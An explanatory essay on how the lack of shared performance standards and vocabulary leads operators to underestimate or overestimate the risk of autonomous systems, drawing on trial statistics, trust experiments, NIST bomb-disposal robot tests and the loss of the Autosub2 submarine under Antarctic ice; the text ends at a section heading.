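# Why the risk of new autonomous systems is underestimated or overestimated when shared performance standards and vocabulary are missing

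## How missing standards lead to two opposite errors

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions for some time without a person directing each one. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, driverless taxis and software agents. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that the boundary is blurred, since a robot may plan its own path while a distant controller sets the goal. A system's operator is the person or organisation that decides whether and how to use it.

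Someone who buys a ladder seldom has to work out how safe it is, because engineers settled long ago what a ladder must carry and how to test it. New kinds of autonomous systems often lack such agreed standards. Fisher and colleagues looked at standards for robots, medical equipment and cars, among others, and found little or nothing about autonomy in most of them.

Without shared standards, operators have to judge a new system from demonstrations, sales material and general impressions, and can go wrong in two directions. If they underestimate the likelihood or severity of harm, they use a system they should have held back or limited. If they overestimate it, they refuse or restrict a useful system. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three workshops supported by the US National Science Foundation, traces both errors to developers being unable to give good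 grounds for trusting a system. It lists among the results "new and often unjustified risks" and the lost benefit of technology that is "not available when needed most".

Missing standards are a plausible reason why people underestimate or overestimate the risk of new autonomous systems, but there are two other possible explanations. People misjudge machines even when they have good information, and some people benefit from wrong estimates. Knowing exactly what a standard would provide helps in comparing the three explanations.

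### A vacuum cleaner near a staircase

Suppose a small library is considering running a robot vacuum cleaner at night on its upper floor, which has an open staircase. Risk combines the chance of a harm with its severity. Here, those are the chance that the robot falls down the stairs on a given night and the 200 dollars the repair would cost. Each night of robot cleaning saves the library 10 dollars, so using the robot saves money on average if the chance of a fall is below 10/200, or 5 percent, a night.

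If the library's director agrees to bear that chance, then 5 percent is the acceptable risk, meaning the chance of a stated harm that the responsible person or body has agreed to bear. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, define a safe system as one that does not cause injury or loss of life above a "tolerable" level, but that definition cannot be applied until someone sets the level.

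A requirement states what a system must do, under which conditions and how reliably, in terms that someone can check. "Clean the floor safely" is too vague to qualify, so a library buying a robot cleaner might instead write "Vacuum the upper floor between ten at night and six in the morning, with the lights off and the chairs in place, and fall down the stairs on fewer than one night in twenty." Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, ask that requirements be well-defined, complete and valid. The library could fail on any of these counts. It might leave open whether a cleaner hanging by one wheel has fallen, omit that the lights will be off, or ask only for no falls, which a cleaner that never leaves its charging dock would satisfy. Without a requirement, the library cannot tell a seller what it needs and will probably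 end up comparing suction power and price. Topcu and colleagues call the lack of clear requirements for new categories of autonomous systems "a significant bottleneck" for checking them.

Operating conditions are the places, weather, traffic and tasks for which a system is designed. For vehicles, they are called the operational design domain. Thieme and colleagues note that if these conditions include night-time, the sensors have to work in poor light. They add that designers must also decide what the system should do outside these conditions, and that stopping is not always the safest response. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that stops at a wet patch may avoid damage to itself but block a fire door.

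A capability description is the seller's counterpart to a requirement. It states what a system has been shown to do, under which conditions and how reliably. For the cleaner, it might read "no falls in 59 nights on a carpeted floor with an open staircase, in darkness". When nobody has written such a description, a demonstration tends to take its place. The salesman sets the cleaner on a table, and it rolls to the edge and turns back. This shows that the machine can detect an edge but gives almost no information on how often it does so, and the salesman chose the table, the lighting and the moment.

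The trade needs a standard test method to make two sellers' figures comparable. This is an agreed apparatus, procedure and measure for testing a capability, without a pass mark. For example, a system could approach a step of fixed height on a platform with a carpet of fixed darkness a hundred times from set angles, and the tester would report the number of falls. A performance standard adds a pass mark, so it sets both an agreed level of performance that a system must reach and an agreed way to measure it. (Fisher and colleagues use "standard" more broadly, for any expert document that guides people in proving compliance.) Without a performance standard, nobody knows how much evidence is enough, so one library may buy after a single demonstration while another insists on a year of records, and each can call its policy sensible.

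A comparison baseline is the existing practice that a new system's risk is compared with, in this case cleaning by a person, which also causes some breakage. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and colleagues build theirs from claims, arguments and evidence. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the writer splits it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one. The writer then looks for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. For the library, one defeater would be that all 59 trial nights took place on pale carpet, while the library's carpet is black.

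### What ten clean trials can prove

Suppose the seller lends the library a cleaner for ten nights and it never falls. If its true chance of falling is p per night, the chance of n nights without a fall is (1−p)^n. A high p makes such a record unlikely but does not rule it out. The zero-failure bound is the highest failure rate still compatible, at a stated confidence, with a record of trials without failure. At 95 percent confidence, it is the value of p at which such a record would occur only one time in twenty, so the library solves (1−p)^n = 0.05 and gets p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten nights the bound is 26 percent, more than five times the rate at which the cleaner stops paying for itself. Thirty nights without a fall lower the bound to 9.5 percent, and it takes 59 to bring it just below 5 percent.

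| Clean nights (n) | Zero-failure bound, 95% confidence | Shortcut 3/n | Chance of this record if the true rate is 2% | Chance of this record if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 82% | 11% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 55% | 0.1% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 5.1% | 30% | under 0.001% |

Ten nights without a fall are some evidence that a cleaner is safe, since they are about eight times likelier if it falls on 2 percent of nights than if it falls on 20 percent. But what someone should conclude from them depends heavily on their prior beliefs. Suppose an optimist thinks that nine cleaners in ten are of the 2 percent sort and the rest are of the 20 percent sort, while a pessimist thinks the reverse. Before the trial, the optimist puts the chance of a fall at 3.8 percent a night and the pessimist puts it at 18.2 percent. If both update correctly by Bayes' rule after the ten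 nights, their estimates drop to 2.3 percent and about 12 percent. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, yet both can cite the same trial while the optimist still plans to buy the cleaner and the pessimist still plans to refuse it.

One of them is nevertheless wrong about this cleaner. If its true rate is 2 percent, the pessimist gives up an average gain of 6 dollars a night. If it is 20 percent, the optimist loses 30 dollars a night. More evidence would settle the matter: after 30 clean nights the pessimist's estimate falls to 2.4 percent and the two agree. (They get there before the 59th night because they have assumed that only two sorts of cleaner exist. The zero-failure bound needs no such assumption.)

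The table's shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1−p is close to −p. The bound is therefore roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials. The number of trials needed is likewise about 3 divided by the target rate, so a harm acceptable once in a million uses requires about three million clean trials. The rule is useful but easy to misuse, because it holds only under assumptions that operators seldom check. The trials must be independent, and ten nights on one floor with the same furniture may amount to little more than one trial repeated. The system must also stay unchanged, so an overnight software update strictly resets the count to zero. Finally, the test conditions must match those of actual use.

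The seller must also report every trial. A cleaner that falls one night in five will eventually go ten nights in a row without falling, which takes about 42 nights on average. If the seller reports only those last ten nights, buyers learn very little about how often the cleaner falls.

A pass mark can also reject good machines. Suppose the library demanded 59 nights without a fall. A cleaner with a true fall rate of 2 percent per night, well worth having, would fail that test 70 percent of the time. Allowing one fall in 93 nights gives the same protection against bad cleaners and raises the good one's chance of passing from 30 to 44 percent, but the trial takes longer. Topcu and colleagues make the general point that demanding too much assurance may stifle innovation, while demanding too little puts the public at risk. A performance standard settles how much evidence is enough, and how well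 it does so depends on how the people who set it weighed these two errors.

### Misuse and disuse

According to psychologists, people can also go wrong when they have the evidence in front of them. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley named the ways reliance on automation fails. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring the machine or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which become likely when designers forget how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose the robot cleaner's edge sensor detects every staircase and mistakes only 1 percent of dark rugs and shadows for edges. If one patch of dark floor in a thousand is a real edge, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false, and the owner will soon stop using the machine.

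Misuse and disuse are behaviors, whereas underestimating and overestimating risk are errors of belief. They usually occur together, but the staff might shelve an excellent cleaner just because it is noisy. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists operators' misjudgment of the value of the automatic or the manual method as one cause of both misuse and disuse. A description of the system's capabilities might correct that mistake, so the psychological and missing-standards accounts overlap.

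In an experiment on misuse at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire. They recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and did not tell them the purpose, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. For some of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer came out to find the robot lit up and pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, although the doorway they had come in through was marked with exit signs.

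*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly minutes earlier. The remaining volunteers took part in smaller exploratory trials of other failures, in which an experimenter announced that the robot had broken down or the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture in the way. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit.

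The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Another possible explanation is that the volunteers had little information by which to judge it. They had no description of its capabilities, only a sign on its side, and its bad navigation on the way to a meeting was weak evidence about whether it knew the fire exits. Some may also have reasoned that a university would not let its own robot lead them into a fire.

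The same laboratory also found the opposite, which makes the result harder to generalise. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, put 129 people recruited online into a virtual building and told them that they would survive only if they got out in time. Each chose whether to use a guide robot, went through a maze, and then chose again for a second maze. A good robot went straight to the exit. A bad one either stopped in a corner with no exit or took a roundabout route that needed about 90 seconds, when each round ended after 60. Among those who had used the robot the first time, 29 of 30 chose it again after good guidance, but only 31 of 60 after bad. In a companion experiment with 106 people, the researchers offered a one-dollar bonus for speed instead of telling participants that their survival was at stake.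 This time, 42 of 60 went back to a robot that had failed them, some out of curiosity, even though reported trust in it had dropped by 53 percent.

People kept relying on a bad robot in a smoky corridor and when a small bonus was at stake, but about half stopped relying on one in an emergency simulated on a screen. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger raises trust, perhaps because frightened people hand over responsibility. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, warns that researchers cannot assume that laboratory results show how people behave in a real emergency, which weakens both findings. Human misjudgement is real, but it can explain either error after the event and gives little help in predicting which one will occur.

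There is more evidence on disuse, and it is more consistent. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose whether to stake a cash bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. The human forecaster was usually the participant, but in the last study it was another person. Three experiments, with 361, 206 and 354 participants in a university laboratory, used forecasts of how well business students had done on their course. The other two, with 410 and 1,036 participants online, used forecasts of how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. In four of the experiments, the researchers varied whether participants saw the model's results, a human's, both or neither before choosing. In the experiment with 206 people, everyone saw both.

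The model outperformed human forecasters every time, with humans making 15 to 29 percent more error in the student forecasts and 90 to 97 percent more in the airline forecasts. Yet in all four experiments that varied whether participants saw the model perform, those who had seen it, and therefore seen it err, were less likely to bet on it. Seeing a human err, usually by more, did not have this effect on willingness to bet on the human. Of the participants who saw both perform, 83 percent saw the model do better, and in three of the four experiments even they chose the model significantly less often than people who had not seen it perform. The difference was not always large. In the biggest study, among participants who thought the model was likelier than themselves to make a perfect forecast, 63 percent of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55 percent of those who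 had.

This seems to contradict the view that better information cures disuse, since information is what put people off. But the information came one forecast at a time, and participants had no benchmark to compare it with. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six. Anyone who expects 30 and gets six will be disappointed, even if the model is twice as accurate as the alternative. The experiments did not test whether stating both error rates in advance would have prevented the disappointment. They also used forecasting formulas rather than machines that act, with only a few dollars at stake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) offers some support from business, citing a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use forecasting algorithms and those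 that did made fewer errors. However, well-run firms may be better at both adopting algorithms and forecasting.

### Who pays for the mistake

The remaining explanation doesn't depend on mistaken beliefs. The library set its limit of 5 percent by dividing what it gains from a night's cleaning by what it loses in a fall. People inside and around the library have different gains and losses, so their limits differ. A night manager who gets a dollar's worth of credit for each night's saving but would suffer a hundred dollars' worth of blame for a machine wrecked on the stairs has a limit of 1 percent. A salesman who earns 5 dollars for each night of rental and loses 20 dollars' worth of goodwill per fall has a limit of 25 percent.

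Even when everyone knows the true rate, their decisions can look as if they overestimated or underestimated the risk. At 3 percent, the manager refuses the cleaner, though the library would come out 4 dollars ahead each night. At 12 percent, the salesman still recommends it, though the library would lose 14 dollars a night.

The same logic applies to public officials. When a machine that an official approved causes an accident, the victim is known and the permit carries the official's signature. The harm from turning down a useful machine is spread thinly over people who never learn of it, so the public blames officials for accidents and hardly ever for refusals. This familiar argument is persuasive, but it is an inference about how blame works, and direct measurements are much scarcer than experiments on trust. Topcu and colleagues do list industry's profit motive among the interests that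 society has to balance. Thieme and colleagues report a remark from an earlier workshop that technical specialists are "by nature optimistic", which would lead them to underestimate risk even without a financial incentive.

Incentives can also explain why standards are missing. A seller whose robot cleaner does badly on dark carpet has little reason to help write a test that includes dark carpet. An official, however, may welcome a standard because a machine that passed an agreed test is easier to defend after an accident.

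The explanations overlap, so a case can seldom prove one and rule out the others, but each leads to different expectations. If missing standards are the cause, some people should overestimate the risk and others underestimate it from the same thin evidence, and their estimates should converge once they have agreed tests and clear capability descriptions. If ordinary misjudgement is the cause, the error should persist even when people have good information, as it did for many of Dietvorst's participants. If incentives are the cause, people should err in the direction that benefits them financially or protects them from blame, and a change in who pays for accidents should change their behaviour even when the evidence stays the same. Eight cases follow, from bomb-disposal robots to AI agents.

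## Bomb-disposal and rescue robots: repeatable tests in place of demonstrations

A bomb-disposal robot lets a technician inspect, move or disable a suspicious package from a safe distance. If the robot gets stuck, someone may have to put on protective gear and walk up to the package instead. Most of these robots have little autonomy. A person steers them by radio or cable, though some can right themselves after a fall or drive back into radio range. They are still a useful first case because police, fire and military teams bought them for years before there was a common way to measure their performance.

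In *Adam Jacoff*, a Service to America Medals profile of the engineer who led the later work on tests, Philip Mattson of the US Department of Homeland Security recalls people turning up at incident sites with robots and announcing, "I have this great thing." The responders didn't know what the robots could do or how to use them. Buyers who wrote lists of requirements often did no better, according to the *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Their requirements tended to conflict, such as low weight and a strong arm, and they ended up disappointed, overcharged or both.

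The gap between sales material and performance could be wide. *Ground Drones Falling Apart* (2003) describes Boeing executives at a trade fair playing an animation of robot tanks teaming up to attack an enemy. A real 30-pound military robot for detecting chemical and biological agents had an 80 percent failure rate. In trials it needed new batteries every hour and a half, and cold or rain stopped it.

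### What the field records showed

Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, analysed two years of failures in 13 robots of seven models. The robots ran for an average of eight hours between failures and were available for work less than half the time. A short demonstration would not have shown this. If failures come at a constant average rate, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−t/8), so such a robot would complete a half-hour demonstration 94 percent of the time but a twelve-hour shift only 22 percent of the time.

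In a wider review, *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, Carlson and Murphy (2005) covered ten studies and 15 robot models and put the average time between failures at 6 to 20 hours. Carlson (2004) explains in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* that the figure depends on what counts as a failure. In two of the studies that Carlson used, operators could repair two-thirds of the failures on the spot. A seller who ignores these repairs and a buyer who counts them could therefore truthfully quote very different figures for the same robot.

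The military had evidence that its robots broke down often, so missing data cannot be the whole explanation. An Army test office at Fort Leonard Wood ran eight of the ten studies, and one study from 1997 had already recorded 35 failures in 32 days. But buyers lacked a common form for that evidence, which would have let them compare one robot with another.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the first known use of robots in urban search and rescue. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) reports that in the first eleven days rescuers called robots to the rubble of the World Trade Center eight times and used them four times. The robots inspected eight voids, spending an average of under seven minutes in each. They found human remains but no survivors. One robot shed a track, probably because heat had softened the rubber, and a piece of metal jammed another. A third lost its radio link seven minutes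 into a run. Its safety rope broke when the operators tried to pull the robot out, and they never recovered it.

Murphy, who led one of the robot teams, concludes that the robots did well, judging them mainly by whether rescuers accepted them. Tom Haus, a Los Angeles fire captain who watched robots fail to cross the rubble, told Service to America Medals that they "weren't effective". Murphy and Haus may have watched different robots, but they also judged them by different measures. Without an agreed standard for what a rescue robot must do, neither could show that the other was wrong.

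Some rescuers may also have made the opposite error and turned down useful machines. Murphy thinks teams probably underused the robots, partly because none of them knew the technology and many pictured the much larger machines that bomb squads use. She gives more weight to the fact that the site offered few chances to search. Federal teams also rejected the Packbot, a robot that could move better through larger voids, because it was obviously an early prototype. They may have been right, since it could not get all the way up a muddy staircase when its operators tried it unofficially in a damaged building nearby. A record of repeated climbs on wet stairs would have given the teams better evidence than the robot's appearance.

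### One test, step by step

In 2005, the Department of Homeland Security engaged NIST to develop such tests. ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, reviews them through a committee that gives robot makers, emergency responders and test administrators equal representation. By September 2025, according to NIST's *Performance of Emergency Response Robots*, the project had developed more than 50 test methods and ASTM had standardised more than 20.

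NIST distinguishes test methods from equipment specifications. A specification describes a robot's physical features, such as its size, shape and connectors. This helps buyers who want interchangeable parts but can shut out new designs. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* defines a test method by its apparatus, procedure, metric and fault condition. The method leaves the robot's design open, so a robot may climb stairs on tracks, wheels or legs.

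The stair test, for example, uses a staircase that testers can set as steep as 45 degrees, with wooden or steel treads, wet or dry, in light or darkness. Walls on either side leave a passage 0.6, 1.2 or 2.4 metres wide. The buyer chooses the width to match where the robot will work, so a robot for boarding aircraft is tested in the narrow passage even if it is small enough to climb the wide one easily.

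Before testing begins, the testers weigh and photograph the robot and record its batteries, radio, tracks and arm. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* requires them to keep this configuration for the whole suite, usually 20 to 30 tests. Otherwise, a maker could remove the arm for the stairs and put it back for the lifting test, and the buyer would see two good results that no single configuration could achieve.

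The maker supplies an expert operator because NIST wants to measure the best performance the robot can give, on the principle that no seller should promise more. The operator sits out of sight and hearing of the staircase, relying on what the robot transmits, and drives it over the stairs repeatedly. The testers count completed repetitions and also record the time, mainly to measure efficiency.

A fault is a failure that stops the robot from continuing, such as getting stuck, breaking down or losing its control software. The operator may then walk over, return the robot to the start and spend up to ten minutes repairing it, using tools, tape and cable ties but no spare parts. The testers record each repair, so an engineer can see whether the same track keeps coming off.

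A robot passes after 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with at most one or 30 with at most three, according to Jacoff, Virts and Saidi, who work on the project at NIST. NIST illustrates this with an invented results form for a robot that loses its right track on the seventh repetition, flips over on the thirteenth and drops its camera on the twenty-eighth. The robot passes because it completes the other 27 repetitions, which leaves it with three faults in 30.

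### How much a pass proves

The result is this lenient because NIST and ASTM require only about 80 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence. At that confidence, the zero-failure bound is 15 percent after 10 clean repetitions and 5 percent after 30. Both bounds are a little over half what they would be at the 95 percent confidence used for the library's robot cleaner. Robots seldom need 30 clean repetitions, because testers can move on to a harder setting after 10.

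The three stopping points give a weak robot three chances to pass, so the confidence calculation has to include all three. A robot with a true failure rate of one repetition in five has a 10.7 percent chance of passing after 10 repetitions, a further 2.9 percent chance after 20 and a further 5.9 percent chance after 30. Its total chance of passing is 19.5 percent, so it is rejected about four times in five, which matches the test's stated 80 percent confidence. A robot that fails on one repetition in twenty passes 95 percent of the time. This is a sensible balance between passing bad robots and rejecting good ones for a test that usually takes less than an hour.

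Retries weaken this protection. Makers may repeat a test as often as they like and withhold results they dislike, although every attempt after the first must run the full 30 repetitions. The robot that fails one time in five has a 12 percent chance of passing each retry. Over a first attempt and four retries, it is slightly more likely than not to pass at least once. The form has a space for the trial number, so a careful buyer can treat a pass on the fifth attempt with suspicion.

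NIST allows makers to withhold results so that they will attempt hard tests without fear of the consequences. This concession to commercial incentives is probably necessary, since makers who expected to be embarrassed could decline to take part. But when a maker abstains from a test or withholds its result, the form carries a large "abstained" mark. If the task is essential, NIST advises buyers to treat the robot as having failed until it succeeds.

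Passing the stair test is also weak evidence that a robot can complete a whole mission. Jacoff and colleagues suggest representing a building search by tests of doors, stairs, hallways, dexterity and eyesight. If a robot were exactly 80 percent reliable at each and the failures were independent, it would complete all five without a fault only about 33 percent of the time. NIST therefore lets a test's sponsor require more than 80 percent reliability for missions in which failure is unacceptable.

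NIST also leaves buyers to decide which tests matter and how steep, dark or narrow the setting must be. A bomb squad that expects to board buses and a platoon that wants to throw a camera over a wall need different machines, so a single pass mark would be too strict for one and too lax for the other. The drawback is that every small police department has to work out its own performance standard. NIST's tests show how well a robot climbs, but the department has to know what stairs its robot will face and what failure rate is acceptable.

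### A catalogue of what robots can do

NIST collects the test results in a database called the Response Robot Capabilities Compendium, which in effect describes each robot's capabilities in a common format. A buyer can pick the tests that matter, set a minimum result for each and see which robots remain.

Repeatable tests help reduce both underestimates and overestimates of risk. A squad that needs a robot to climb wet steel stairs can see which robots have done so repeatedly. If a robot has an impressive brochure but no result on those stairs, the chart of test results has no bar for it, and the squad has a reason to doubt it before lives depend on it.

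Buyers make the other error when they ask for too much. In NIST's chart of eight light reconnaissance robots, the fastest averaged 38 metres a minute on sand. A requirement of 40 would rule out all eight, but five would qualify at 38. Without the chart, a buyer might conclude that no robot was good enough and keep sending people, or might pay a company to develop one that was slightly faster.

NIST therefore tells responders to stop specifying "requirements" and instead specify combinations of capabilities that robots have already demonstrated. That is good advice for a buyer who can accept 38 metres a minute, but the best robot on the market may still be unfit for the job. NIST's procedure guards against this by asking buyers to set the minimum performance they will accept. That minimum is effectively a requirement, and buyers have to base it on the mission rather than on what the available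 robots can do.

The largest purchase NIST describes also shows how a test can lead makers to redesign their robots. The US military's organisation for countering improvised bombs chose 27 tests for light reconnaissance robots and initially bought about $32 million worth of robots for field testing in Afghanistan. It wanted robots that soldiers could throw, so NIST built a wall 2.4 metres high and had the makers throw their robots over it. After each throw, the robot had to drive along a circle and read labels on a barrel. The makers were reluctant to throw their robots at first, but some then redesigned wheels and sprockets or changed materials.

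NIST judges the robots finally delivered "clearly more capable and reliable" than the first ones and thinks that, without the process, they would almost certainly have failed in the field at some point. That is believable, since engineers usually improve what they can measure repeatedly. But NIST both designed the tests and judged the result, and there was no comparable batch of untested robots in Afghanistan to compare against.

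### Purchases are not rescues

NIST reports that buyers have used the tests to specify more than $70 million worth of ground robots, up from an earlier figure of $60 million, and that more than 250 civilian and military bomb technicians have used the tests. By September 2025, more than 500 people had taken part in exercises to validate the tests, but this newer count includes manufacturers and test-facility staff, so it does not mean that the number of technicians has doubled. By about 2016, NIST had received 110 requests for test facilities from the country's 466 bomb squads.

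Service to America Medals reports that US military and civilian organizations spend tens of millions of dollars a year on robots for hazardous work. Even at $20 million a year, the $70 million would cover only three and a half years of that spending, while NIST has been working on the tests since 2005.

More importantly, none of these figures measures injuries or bad purchases. The same profile quotes a NATO bomb-disposal leader who credits the team's work with saving his life many times. But the profile was written to honour the project, and his testimony cannot show what would have happened with a robot chosen another way. A better measure would be how often technicians have to approach a device on foot because their robot has failed. Researchers could compare squads that used the tests to choose which robots to buy with squads that did not, if they adjusted for differences in funding and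 training.

In a June 2026 presentation, *The NIST Measurement Science for Robotics and Autonomous Systems (MSRAS) Program*, Saidi (2026) still lists underused equipment, unreliable systems and difficulty in comparing robots among the problems of emergency response. He names a lack of standards as one cause, alongside underfunded agencies, expensive equipment, limited technical knowledge and old habits. This supports the view that missing standards contribute to poor decisions about robots, but it also suggests that many robots will stay unused even with better tests. A department that cannot afford training may be right not to use its robot.

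Test results can also mislead people about conditions in the field. NIST deliberately builds abstract apparatus from cheap materials such as plywood so that a laboratory in Japan can reproduce a result from Maryland, but disaster sites are less orderly. In *AAAI/RoboCup-2001 Urban Search and Rescue Events*, Murphy, Blitch and Casper (2002) compared the World Trade Center site with an early NIST test course, which robots had used in a competition weeks before the 2001 attacks, and found that the course "missed the mark". Most of the voids at the real site were full of paper, and the robots sank into it. An eye-chart test with a rested operator would probably not have predicted that tired searchers would identify only one of three sets of remains in one video, even though several of them watched it repeatedly.

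Published results can also mislead because they come from an expert operator and show the best performance to expect from the robot. An ordinary squad that expects to match them will underestimate the risk. NIST addresses this by having squad members run the same tests on the same robot and score themselves as a percentage of the expert's rate. One suggested scale calls anyone below 40 percent a novice.

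To bring the tests closer to real work, NIST places them inside training scenarios. In one, a robot enters a commuter bus and removes packages of different weights from under a seat, on a seat and on an overhead shelf. In another, it searches beneath nine parked trailers for suspicious objects and small eye charts. The charts let trainers score the robot rather than rely on an impression, and they can compare this score with the one from the bare test lane to see how much the setting lowers it. Jacoff and colleagues say the tests prepare people for scenario training and do not replace it. However, a scenario is harder to repeat exactly than a test lane, and the trainers still choose what goes wrong in it.

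### From ground robots to small drones

NIST has extended the same approach to small drones and now has more than 30 tests for them. Pilots begin indoors or inside a netted enclosure, where they can practise without entering the national airspace. Working indoors also lets testers control wind and light. Pilots fly set paths, such as circles and spirals, and identify targets along the way. Testers can then repeat the task outdoors or in a mock disaster and measure how far the score drops.

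The National Fire Protection Association included ten of these tests in NFPA 2400, its standard for public-safety drones. Five cover manoeuvring and five cover the use of the camera and other payloads. In NFPA 2400, the tests measure pilots' proficiency, and each organisation still sets its own passing score. A fire chief can therefore learn from them whether a pilot can hold a drone steady and read a label with its camera, but not how often the drone itself will fail.

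## Robot submarines under Antarctic ice: expert judgement where failure data are scarce

Engineers can send a bomb-disposal robot up the same staircase thirty times because they can retrieve it when it fails, but a robot submarine that fails under an Antarctic ice shelf is usually lost. An ice shelf is the floating edge of a continental ice sheet, typically about 180 metres thick at its seaward end, above a water-filled cavity. Scientists want to know how warm seawater enters these cavities and melts the ice, but Ackley and colleagues explain that for a long time they could observe the cavities through little more than a few drill holes. An autonomous submarine can travel tens of kilometres into a cavity along a route its operators program in advance.

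Britain's National Oceanography Centre sent its vehicle Autosub2 under the Fimbul ice shelf in early 2005. The first mission succeeded, but on the second, on 16 February, the centre lost the vehicle beneath 250 metres of ice, some 15 kilometres from the shelf's edge, according to Griffiths and Trembanis in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*. The National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub* adds that a beacon gave the team the vehicle's exact position, but they had no way of getting it out. Fazackerley (2005), in *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'*, puts the vehicle's cost at £1.5 million. A submarine in trouble in open water can float up and radio its position, but floating up under an ice shelf pins it against the ice.

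The board of inquiry had no wreck to examine, so it had to estimate what had gone wrong. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, reports that the board thought an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. It put a 52 percent chance on a manufacturing or assembly fault and 14 percent on a design error. The board accepted that the team's engineering was sound, but considered the lack of a formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk in design decisions "a major management weakness".

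The loss alone does not show that anyone underestimated the risk. An owner who accepts a one-in-three chance of loss should expect to lose the vehicle about one time in three. To tell misjudgement from bad luck, someone has to record beforehand the chance of loss the owner accepts and the chance the engineers expect. After the inquiry, the centre built a process for recording both and used it before sending a new vehicle, Autosub3, under Pine Island Glacier in January 2009.

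### The owner's limit and the scientist's list

The owner, in this case the centre's director, first states an acceptable probability of losing the vehicle on a set of missions. Griffiths and Trembanis derive this limit from the vehicle's cost, its running costs, how much use the owner has already had from it and the owner's appetite for risk. The lead scientist, in this case Adrian Jenkins of the British Antarctic Survey, then lists the missions he needs and how far each would go in open water, under sea ice and under the shelf. The technical team estimates the chance of loss for each set. If the estimate is below the limit, the missions go ahead. Otherwise the team has to reduce the risk or drop missions.

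The probability of loss was hard to estimate because only two autonomous submarines had gone under an ice shelf by 2007. Their owners had lost both, one on its first such mission and Autosub2 on its second. With two losses in three missions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the loss rate runs from 9 to 99 percent.

Autosub3 had a longer record, but all of it came from open water. In *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, Brito and Griffiths count 67 faults in about 2,200 kilometres. That is one fault every 32 kilometres or 5.4 hours, a slightly higher rate than that of breakdowns among the ground robots in Carlson and Murphy's review. The team could expect about two faults on a 60-kilometre mission. None of the 67 had led to the loss of the centre's vehicle, but some might have done so under ice.

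In *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008) therefore asked experts to estimate the probability that each of the 63 faults then on record would have led to the loss of the vehicle if it had happened in open water, near the coast, under sea ice or under an ice shelf. Griffiths had earlier made such judgements alone, and critics found that too insular because he was close to the team that developed Autosub. This time ten experts from outside Britain took part, and the model uses the answers of the eight who responded in this form. Their experience ranged from one and a half to 20 years. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and the analysts weighted the answers by these ratings when averaging them.

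One of the faults was a network failure that made the vehicle abort its mission and surface. Adam Skarke, one of the eight, put the chance of losing it at 0.001 in open water, 0.004 near the coast, 0.05 under sea ice and 0.8 under an ice shelf. He gave the last figure the lowest possible confidence rating.

### Optimists and pessimists

The experts disagreed widely. Averaged over all the faults, their estimates for an ice shelf ranged from 0.07 for Clayton Jones to 0.39 for Rob McEwen. Some of the disagreement arose because the experts imagined different conditions. Brito and Chang (2018), in *On the Reliability of Experts’ Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk*, recall that experts judging a network failure near the coast had not been told what sort of coast it was, so some assumed that the vehicle would run onto a beach and others that it would hit rocks.

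Brito and colleagues listed 16 points they thought the experts should reconsider. They traced 15 of these to misunderstood assumptions and one to a bias in judgement. This is fairly direct evidence that a poor description of conditions can distort estimates of risk, though it covers only the disagreements that the analysts thought they could resolve. The estimates for the Antarctic campaign still used the experts' first answers.

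The analysts split the eight experts into optimists, who mostly gave low probabilities, and pessimists, who often gave high ones, instead of averaging all their answers together. An expert's group could change with the environment. McEwen was among the optimists about open water, where his average was 0.003, but he gave the highest average of all for ice shelves. The optimists' model for ice shelves is based on just two experts, and Brito and colleagues are inconsistent about which two. Their table of groups lists Jones and Tom Curtin, but their discussion of the answers names Jones and Barbara Fletcher, whose average of 0.07 was well below Curtin's 0.20.

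### From judgements to a survival curve

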